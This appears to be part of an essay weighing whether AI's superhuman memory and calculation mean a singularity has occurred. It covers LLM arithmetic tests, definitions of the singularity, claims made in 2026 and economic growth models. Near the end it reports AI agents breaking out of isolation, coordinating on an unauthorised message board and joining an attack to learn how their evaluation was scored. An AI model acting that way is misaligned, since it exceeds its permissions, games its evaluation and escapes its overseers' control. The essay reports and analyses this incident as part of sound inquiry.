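The 2023 figures no longer describe leading models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested models on multiplication without written steps. Most of the models got over 90% of three-digit problems right, and GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit problems right, but the models still failed at five-digit problems.

Accuracy depends on how much work a problem requires. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same multiplications as text, as pictures and, where possible, as speech. They scored difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits. By this measure, 47 × 36 scores 16, and two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. Accuracy fell steeply as the score rose, often to nearly zero above 100. The models read the digits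 correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so most mistakes came from calculating.

A small error rate per step is enough to cause such a fall. If each step fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, an answer that takes 50 steps will be right only about 60% of the time.

Language models also make mistakes in long additions. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, the accuracy of every model that could not run code fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. In many of the errors, the model carried from a column that added up to exactly 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to exactly 10. A method that partly relies on estimating size would be weakest at these points. Together with the sideways shifts, these carrying errors account for roughly nine in ten of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1,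 and about 63% of those by GPT-5. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Small models still make many mistakes. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five of them on 16,991 multiplications, none larger than a three-digit number times a four-digit one. The best model got 60.8% right and the worst 25.0%.

The wrong answers were usually close. Those of Qwen3.5-2B, a small Chinese model, were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was odd or even like the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A model that stored numbers partly by whether their digits were odd or even might make this kind of error. But the effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in models from Google and Meta, so it is not a general feature of language models.

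### Writing out the steps

Most people cannot multiply five-digit numbers in their heads, so they write down the steps. A model can do the same. Each partial product becomes text in the context window, where the model can use it later, and each new token gives the network another round of computation.

A model can still make a mistake in one of the steps. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows Qwen3-8B multiplying 62 by 79. The model correctly wrote 558 for 9 × 62 and 4,340 for 70 × 62, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further training, it got the addition right.

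The strongest models now seem able to handle much longer numbers. *LLM Mental Math*, by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), tested models on seven multiplications, five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Some models wrote out their working. One replaced 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make the multiplication easier. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right.

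This was an informal test with few questions. Reportedly, no model solved the largest product in May 2025, but that result is doubtful because the answer key was wrong. The programming language JavaScript had rounded the correct 18-digit answer because its ordinary number format keeps only about 16 digits. Computer arithmetic is exact only when the programmer chooses a format that can hold every digit.

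### Calling a calculator

A model with access to a calculator does not have to do the arithmetic itself. A developer describes the calculator in the context window. The model writes a request in the required form, and ordinary software does the calculation and returns the result to the window as text.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a test of whether models can judge when they need such help. The questions range from easy ones like 20 + 20 to hard ones like 39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703 − 702,386,298. A model can pass the hard expression to the calculator and get back 13,340,252,482,137,117,062,528.

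A model that runs a program to do arithmetic still has to copy the numbers into the program and the result back out correctly. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short programs, and it was the only model whose accuracy did not drop far below 100% on long additions. It made its few mistakes when it failed to run a program or miscopied the result.

Everyday problems leave more room for error because the model also has to choose the calculation. Omni Calculator, which offers online calculators and so has an interest in the outcome, reports that every model in its benchmark still makes calculation errors. It says that models sometimes predict a number even when they could run code, and that they round intermediate results too early.

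### What one sum costs

A language model uses far more computation than a calculator to produce a correct answer. For each token, it performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. If it answers 36 + 59 with the single token "95", the sum takes at least 200 billion operations, compared with one for a processor's adder.

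If the model writes out its working in 150 tokens, the total rises to 30 trillion operations. A request to a calculator might take 30 tokens, or 6 trillion operations, nearly all of them used to write the request. ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1946, would have needed about nine years to do just the multiplications for one token.

People may be even less efficient at arithmetic than language models. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match a brain. At that rate, a person would use 7 × 10^15 operations in the seven seconds it takes to add two five-digit numbers. A model that gives the answer in two tokens needs less than a ten-thousandth of that. Brains and language models are both huge general systems, and addition uses almost none of what they can do.

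### The model alone and the model with its tools

Whether AI has surpassed people in calculation depends on whether "AI" means the model alone or the model with its tools. A leading model that answers at once, without written steps or tools, multiplies four-digit numbers with 98.5% accuracy, which very few people can match in their heads. But it does not beat the best human. Aaryan Shukla multiplied eight-digit numbers in about 15 seconds per problem, while the leading models could not reliably multiply even five-digit numbers without writing anything down.

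The best models have multiplied nine-digit numbers correctly by writing out the steps, and may now match the best human mental calculators. However, none of these tests timed the models against people, and a person who can also write out the steps is much harder to beat than one working mentally.

A language model with a calculator easily beats any unaided person at arithmetic, but the calculator alone does too. The model turns a question in words, such as how much paint a room needs, into the right expression. That is a useful ability, but it is different from calculation, in which machines overtook people in the 1940s.

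Step 2 of the argument is therefore much weaker for language models than for computers in general. Models with tools outperform humans at arithmetic because an ordinary computer does the calculation. Without tools, models have only recently become good at arithmetic, and they still fail when the numbers are long enough.

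## What different definitions of the singularity require

Step 3 of the argument, that a singularity has occurred in any field where machines surpass people, depends on what "singularity" means. Some of the writers who gave the word its present use require minds greater than human ones, while others require only that technology keeps speeding up until life changes beyond recognition.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

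The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on early electronic computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

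Later writers, including Ray Kurzweil, quote this as von Neumann's own statement, but it is Ulam's summary, and Ulam does not record which of the two men chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it never settles towards any of them. Ulam does not explain whether they meant the phrase that strictly. The remark describes acceleration and a break with the familiar way of life, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

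In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would probably build one before 2000. He did not call the result a singularity, but many later definitions start from his.

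Good's definition is demanding because it covers "all" intellectual activities. A machine that beat everyone at everything except understanding jokes would fail it. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would need some physical form of both memory and meaning, but he treated recall as one part of the design.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Once such entities existed, progress would become so fast that people would have to discard their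 existing models of the world.

For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He thought von Neumann had still been considering normal technological progress. Without superhuman minds, in his view, that progress would only produce more riches than people could absorb.

Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weakly superhuman", and thought that a strongly superhuman mind would be profoundly different. In his example, a dog's mind running at very high speed might never reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. A calculator is not even weakly superhuman, because it has no human-equivalent mind to speed up.

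For Vinge, a lead in calculation, however large, is not enough for a singularity. He described a future without one, in which machines are very powerful and process signals superbly, but nothing ever "wakes up". Hardware stops improving because people cannot automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would probably regard this future as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

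Computers could still help bring about a singularity. In 1993, Vinge thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He saw such partnerships as an early stage of a path to superhuman intelligence that might be easier than AI.

### Kurzweil's merger of people and machines

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected it to result from combining the knowledge in human brains with the greater capacity, speed and knowledge-sharing of machines. Afterwards, in his view, there would be no distinction between human and machine.

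Superhuman memory and calculation are part of Kurzweil's singularity. He listed the ability to "remember billions of facts precisely and recall them instantly" among the traditional strengths of machines, yet he still expected the singularity to be decades away.

Kurzweil also considered a lead over all people together. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation as follows:

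1. All living human brains together perform about 10^26 computations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 computations per second, and the world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new machines will therefore equal all human brains (10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26).
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 computations per second, so each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

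Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, his third stage, when machines would have a billion times the capacity of human intelligence. He did not count the second stage, when the capacities would be equal, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason why a billionfold lead would transform the world when equal capacity would not.

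On his website, Kurzweil instead says the singularity will come when technical progress is so fast that people without enhanced brains cannot follow it. This test is closer to Vinge's definition and does not depend on any particular amount of computing.

### Yudkowsky's three schools and Eden's summary

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a core claim and a stronger one:

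- Accelerating Change, which he associated with Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and so keeps speeding up. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, from which forecasters can predict when new technologies will arrive.
- Event Horizon, Vinge's school, holds that minds greater than human ones will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a mind will do takes one at least as intelligent.
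- Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that more intelligent minds will create still more intelligent ones. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one other of similar size, so that progress runs away until it reaches physical limits.

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. The forecaster is predicting what the second school considers unpredictable and assuming a steady pace that the third school expects to end.

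Yudkowsky illustrated the second school with Deep Blue. To predict its moves, a person would have to play chess as well as it did. Nobody could work out by hand what the supercomputer LineShine does in one second either, but its programmers know which equations it is solving and can check the solution. Their inability to predict the digits does not make the future of society any harder to predict.

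Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, looked for what the accounts have in common. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, had organised conference sessions on the singularity and helped to edit a book of essays for and against it. He concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century combine three things:

- Acceleration is faster and faster growth in some quantity. Writers have used intelligence, economic output and the number of computations a dollar buys, among others.
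- Discontinuity is a turning point in history. Eden compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can see nothing.
- Superintelligence is intelligence so far beyond the human level that ordinary measures, such as IQ, lose their meaning.

Eden also distinguished two scenarios that people often confuse. In one, artificial superintelligence emerges and may threaten humanity. In the other, people enhance themselves, and some versions of this scenario give them unlimited memory and ever faster recall. Those versions require human memory itself to improve, so a disk drive that outperforms it would not count.

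The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, superintelligence would be no more important than earlier steps towards complexity. Eden counts him as a critic of the singularity, so the combined definition is strict enough that someone can expect superintelligent machines and still deny that there will be a singularity.

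### Exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite

Acceleration can mean two mathematically different things. Let *x* be whatever is growing, such as the speed of a computer. If it always grows in proportion to its size, then

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x = x₀e^(kt),

where x₀ is the starting value and *k* is a constant. This is exponential growth. The doubling time never changes, and *x* is finite at every date, however late.

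Now suppose that the percentage growth rate also rises in proportion to *x*. The equation becomes dx/dt = kx². Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, which rearranges to

x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t).

At t = 1/(kx₀), the bottom of the fraction is zero and *x* is infinite. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic, and they use the term "finite-time blow-up" for reaching infinity at a definite date.

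The table compares the two when x₀ is 1 and *k* is 0.1, so that both start by growing at 10% a year.

| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | the formula no longer applies |

Doubling times explain the difference. The hyperbolic quantity takes 5 years to double the first time, then 2.5 years, then 1.25, and so on. These times add up to 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. The exponential quantity takes 6.9 years for every doubling, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time.

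Only hyperbolic growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, complains that many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. He contrasts 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1, with 2^t, which is finite for every t. Kurzweil accepts the point about his own version, writing that growth rates will remain finite but become so large that technology appears to expand at infinite speed.

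Kurzweil refers to the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth suddenly seems to take off, but the date of the knee depends on the graph's vertical scale. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly says that from any point on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat. The feeling that growth has reached a turning point is therefore poor evidence that it has.

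Walsh also objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. A one-terabyte drive holds 8,000 times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers, but that is only about 13 doublings. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, exponential growth is a straight line. Hyperbolic growth still reaches infinity in a finite time on that scale, so the objection is weaker against definitions of the singularity that require such growth.

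#### A model with both kinds of growth

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), the economist Ihor Kendiukhov defines two kinds of singularity. A weak singularity occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one occurs when machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits rule out actual infinity. The infinite growth in his model represents some abrupt change, after which the model no longer applies.

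Kendiukhov measures machine intelligence by processor speed, which he assumes doubles every 18 months. While people design the machines, growth is exponential, because the designers do not become more intelligent. Once the machines equal their designers, they take over the design work and growth becomes hyperbolic. Blow-up follows about 2.2 years later, whatever the human level was. Kendiukhov set that level at 100 times the machines of 2019, which puts the takeover around 2029 and the blow-up around 2031. He regards this as the earliest plausible date.

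Judging by a rough historical test, processor speed, the model's measure of intelligence, is evidently not a good one. By Carlsmith's preferred figure for the brain, the fastest supercomputer matched it in 2008. If the measure were good, the model would have reached infinity around 2010, but those machines could not design their successors. Kendiukhov himself warns that equal computing power would not automatically mean equal intelligence.

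Any power of *x* greater than 1 in the equation, not just the square, makes *x* infinite in a finite time. But if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, *x* never becomes infinite. Instead, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, the pattern Kurzweil reports for computing.

Chance can also affect when a blow-up happens. Kendiukhov simulated hyperbolic growth with random fluctuations, using settings that gave a blow-up after 25 steps without them. Runs with fluctuations blew up anywhere from 25 to 200 steps in, and some had not done so when the simulation ended at 200. Large fluctuations also made hyperbolic growth look exponential, so steady doubling so far does not rule out a later blow-up.

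### How the lead in memory and calculation compares

The table shows whether AI's lead over humans in memory and calculation meets each definition of the singularity. "Partly met" means that the lead meets some of the conditions, or meets them only if a disputed assumption is true.

| Definition | Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported | accelerating technology, then an end to human affairs as people know them | partly met | computing has accelerated, but human affairs go on in recognisable form |
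| Good | a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | not met | exact storage and arithmetic are only two such activities |
| Vinge | greater than human intelligence | not met | faster calculation does not amount to a superhuman mind |
| Kurzweil | irreversible transformation of human life through a merger of people and machines | partly met | machines have the capacity and speed, but people have not merged with them |
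| Accelerating Change, core claim | technological change that feeds on itself and speeds up | met | computing improved by a few percent a year before 1945 and by 45% a year afterwards |
| Event Horizon, core claim | minds beyond the human level that make the future different in kind | not met | storing records and multiplying numbers do not require such a mind |
| Intelligence Explosion, core claim | minds more intelligent than any person, which create still more intelligent ones | not met | a lead in two abilities does not supply such a mind |
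| Eden | acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together | partly met | the lead shows acceleration only |
| Kendiukhov's weak singularity | machine intelligence greater than human intelligence | partly met | true only if intelligence means computing speed and a brain's speed is near Carlsmith's preferred figure |
| Kendiukhov's strong singularity | machine intelligence that approaches infinity in finite time | not met | computing speed has grown roughly exponentially |

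The lead fully meets only one definition, Accelerating Change, which has no threshold. That definition describes a trend, so it sets no date for a singularity in calculation or anything else. Its strong claim has a mixed record, as the hardware forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil showed. Kurzweil's further claim that the growth rate keeps rising does not fit the fastest supercomputers, whose yearly improvement has slowed since 2006.

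The weak singularity offers the best support for step 3, because it requires only that machines get ahead of humans. But using it this way means equating intelligence with speed, which would make ENIAC more intelligent than any of its programmers. Walsh rejects this view, adapting Vinge's example to point out that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

Language models do not strengthen a claim about memory and calculation alone, because they are worse than ordinary computers at exact storage and arithmetic. Their wider abilities matter much more to Good's and Vinge's definitions, and recent statements that the singularity has begun are based on those abilities.

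### Who said in 2026 that it had begun

*Welcome to the singularity*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2026), collects the main statements on whether the singularity has begun. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Sam Altman agreed in July, the founders of the payments company Stripe in August, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in October. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

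Musk gave no definition of the singularity. According to Live Science, he cited AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. His forecasts imply that he did not mean Good's ultraintelligence. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post from 31 August in which Musk expects AI to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. If machines will not reach that level until then, they do not yet surpass people in all intellectual activities.

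In his June 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity", Altman argued that the transformation would come gradually, as people got used to each new ability of AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this version with Kurzweil's unmistakable break. Altman's version drops discontinuity, one of Eden's three requirements. It is also hard to test, because ordinary life can continue while the singularity is supposedly under way.

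Patrick and John Collison, Stripe's founders, told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", though they admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was economic. Kahn reports that sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year and that the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled. The median new customer in 2026 also had 50% more revenue than the median new customer in 2025 had at the same stage. These figures fit Accelerating Change, but they come from one company and cover less than a year, so they cannot show whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic, or whether it will last.

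Hassabis's metaphor suggests that people are approaching a singularity or have only just entered one. He too did not define the term in the remark Fortune quotes.

Clark (2026) gave the clearest definition, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* describes the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark argues that ideas had been getting harder to find for half a century, as countries employed more researchers but got less from each one, and that AI could now reverse that trend. His examples include viruses that researchers designed with AI, AI systems that operate laboratory equipment, and solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

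Clark quotes Vinge in support, but changes the definition. Vinge's sentence begins "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", and Clark keeps the faster progress but doesn't show that greater-than-human intelligence is driving it. Clark's definition is closer to what Vinge called normal progress and attributed to von Neumann. Mathematics may already meet Clark's definition. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems, and that mathematicians may need months or years to understand them.

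None of these statements relies on machines' lead in memory or arithmetic. If that lead were enough, the singularity would have begun in the 1940s.

### The replies, and whether their facts still hold

In the University of Sydney article, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reply that the singularity requires machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They attribute this definition to Vinge and call it precise. Vinge's essay is broader, since enhanced people would also count, and he presents further improvement as a likely result.

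Riemer and Peter's first objection, that models cannot change their own parameters while running, was still generally true in December 2026. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement but agrees that AI lacks continual learning. He compares it to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day at work. But fixed parameters do not rule out a singularity under Good's definition, which requires a machine to design a better one, because a model could do that without changing itself.

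They also argue that people start every round of training and engineering, even when models help. Clark's lecture supports this only in part. People still direct the work he describes, but models do far more of it than they used to. He says AI now contributes to its own development and that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

Their remaining objection is that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Greg Brockman of OpenAI concedes a similar point in R&D World, calling current models superhuman at many tasks but still weak at some very basic ones. The size of the gap is uncertain. Live Science gives a top AI score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI, a test of learning unfamiliar tasks, while people score close to 100%. The AI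 score dates from 24 July, and developers have released stronger models since.

The ladder argument also undermines Riemer and Peter's definition. They say that asking whether humans or machines are more intelligent "does not compute". If so, nobody could establish that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and their definition could never be met. Good's definition avoids this problem because it compares machines and people activity by activity.

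In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that the people making these claims never define their terms. He was responding to Altman and Musk, and the complaint still applies to them, but not to Clark, who spoke later and offered a definition.

Marcus takes the singularity to be a step beyond AGI, so a machine must first match even experts at everything. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks as a test, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, drafting a legal brief without invented cases and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. AI's recent results in mathematics have weakened the general claim that it cannot make major discoveries, though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. In September, Marcus pointed out that models still make things up, and in late 2026 even the leading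 model on AA-Omniscience still did.

Marcus also cites what he calls the Klarna Effect, in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. This bears on Altman's and Stripe's economic versions of the singularity, but it is weaker evidence against Clark's, because research could speed up even if companies still needed their staff.

Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Live Science that the July break-in at Hugging Face resulted from incompetent security and that the logs showed only "script kiddie automation", the sort of attack an unskilled hacker makes with ready-made tools. That description now looks too dismissive. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on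 an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

However, METR's findings do not make the break-in a singularity. The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, so they were still pursuing the test they had been given. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that OpenAI could still shut these models down. None of the definitions in the table mentions escaping a test, and a fairly simple program could escape a badly secured system.

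Crowcroft accepts that AI is starting to do much of the work of improving AI, but says this is happening slowly. He adds that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and that programmers have long relied on compilers. Anthropic's tenfold increase in code suggests that "slowly" is out of date, although more code does not necessarily mean better models. Crowcroft and Clark agree that AI helps to build AI, but disagree about whether its role is fundamentally different from a compiler's.

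## Whether superhuman calculation sets off self-improvement

A compiler speeds up one part of a programmer's work and leaves the rest to the programmer. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires a machine that can do all the work of designing its successor. If superhuman memory and calculation were enough for that, the claim that a singularity has already happened would be much stronger.

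### Good's loop

Good's argument has four steps:

1. People build a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better machine than people can.
3. The new machine is better at design too, so it can design a better one still.
4. The process repeats, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

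A machine that surpasses people only at arithmetic never completes step 1. A designer has to calculate, but also has to decide what a machine is for, think of new ways to build it and judge whether a test has succeeded. Good did not think calculation was enough. In a remark in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he gives machines the advantage in "routine calculation" and people the advantage in imagination.

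Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already imagined how the loop might start. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

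Good admitted that these expectations might be wrong, and that people might then have to settle for machines with "a modicum of intelligence combined with an immense store". Such machines would be extremely useful for finding information. They would also translate languages and write poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired. Good did not expect them to start an intelligence explosion, so he saw superhuman memory without skill in designing machines as the disappointing outcome.

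### Computers that help to design computers

Engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades. Software places a circuit's components, routes the wires between them and simulates the circuit before anyone builds it. No team could do this by hand for a modern chip with billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Each generation of chips therefore helps engineers design the next, which is part of Good's loop. Yet progress has been roughly exponential, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law.

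A partial loop can produce steady growth. Suppose that designing a new generation of chips takes 12 months of computing and 12 months of human work, and that each generation doubles the speed of computers. The computing takes 12 months for the first generation, 6 for the second and 3 for the third, but the human work still takes 12 months each time. The total time per generation falls from 24 months to 18, then 15, and approaches 12, so speed ends up doubling about once a year.

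Without the human part, the generations would take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into two years, which is a finite-time blow-up. The computers in the two cases start at the same speed and improve by the same factor each generation, so the only difference is whether the loop still needs people.

A simple formula gives the effect of speeding up part of a job. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and suppose that a share *s* of it becomes *k* times faster. The unchanged part takes 1 − *s* and the faster part takes *s*/*k*, so the whole job becomes

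1/((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to different shares.

| Share of the work that becomes faster | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | a trillion times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | a trillion |

If calculation is 30% of the work of designing a machine, making it a trillion times faster shortens a ten-year project to seven years. Nearly all of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. After that, having machines take on new kinds of work helps far more than making them faster at the old kind. For example, raising the share of the work done by machines from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup of the whole project from 10 times to 100 times.

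### Tasks that resist automation

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat production as a large number of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. Their results depend mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the scarcest task, which economists call a weak link, holds back all the others.

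The bottleneck formula assumes an elasticity of one half. If the elasticity were exactly 1, making a share *s* of the work *k* times faster would multiply output by *k* to the power *s*. With a share of 30% and a trillionfold gain, output would rise about 4,000-fold instead of 1.43-fold. People can therefore agree on how fast computers are and still disagree about whether to expect an explosion or a bottleneck, solely because they disagree about how well calculation can replace the rest of the work.

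History suggests that the parts of the economy that improve slowly limit growth, even when calculation becomes much faster. Aghion and colleagues compare Colossus, a British code-breaking machine of 1943, with the fastest supercomputer of 2016 and find that computing speed rose by a factor of about 10^11. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period and may even have slowed. Power stations became only modestly more efficient, because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much work heat can produce. Charles Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desktop computers as they had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

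Economic growth can be steady even while machines take over nearly every task. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Automated goods become so cheap that they stay at about a third of the economy's value, and growth settles at a constant exponential rate. When Aghion and colleagues apply the idea to research, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of researchers per task grows exponentially. This plausibly describes chip design, where each generation of software took over more of the routine work.

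The result changes if machines take over every research task. Then no human bottleneck remains, and the model can produce infinite output in finite time. It does so only if ideas don't become too much harder to find. If the elasticity is 1, a blow-up can happen even earlier. In one example, it is enough to automate half of production and half of research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough. (The published proof contained a mistake, for which the economist Phil Trammell supplied a correction.)

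Aghion and colleagues also consider a machine whose intelligence grows without limit. If production still depends on physical tasks, the direct effect on the economy may be modest, because even a brilliant design for a power station has to obey thermodynamics, and someone has to build it. The effect could be much larger if the machine invented better ways to do physical tasks.

Memory might help here more than calculation. Research has become harder partly because each new researcher must learn more before reaching the limits of what people know. A machine that can take in far more of what people have written could avoid that problem, but it would face the same shortage of easy discoveries as everyone else. In Aghion and colleagues' fishing analogy, AI might improve the fishermen without changing "what is in the pond".

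### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who compiled the long history of computing speeds, also searched economic data for signs of explosive growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. In its model, the economy uses labour and rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, better computers eventually make almost no difference. If it is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production, and growth accelerates without limit.

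He simulated the second case with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. He then listed six signs that such an economy should show and looked for them in US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | ambiguous | the elasticity is close to 1 |
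| productivity growth rises | negative | it peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| capital receives a growing share of income | positive | the share has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| the stock of capital rises ever faster relative to output | negative | the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | positive | the share has risen, but slowly |
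| official statistics hide rapid growth | negative | industries that use computers show no broad acceleration |

For the two positive signs, Nordhaus extended the trends until they reached the levels at which growth took off in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

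The tests are good evidence against an explosion driven by ordinary computers. By 2014 those computers had been far ahead of people in arithmetic for almost 70 years, and the economy had barely reacted. The tests are weaker evidence about AI, because the data end before modern language models and a straight-line projection can't detect a change that has not started. Commenters on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the published version, object that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very specific model of technological change. Also, in Nordhaus's own simulation, decades pass before growth becomes extraordinary.

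More recent evidence does not yet contradict Nordhaus. Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion in 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, though he described US productivity growth as fairly strong but not amazing. However, an explosion could begin inside a few AI companies and take time to appear in national statistics, so researchers have also modelled AI development separately.

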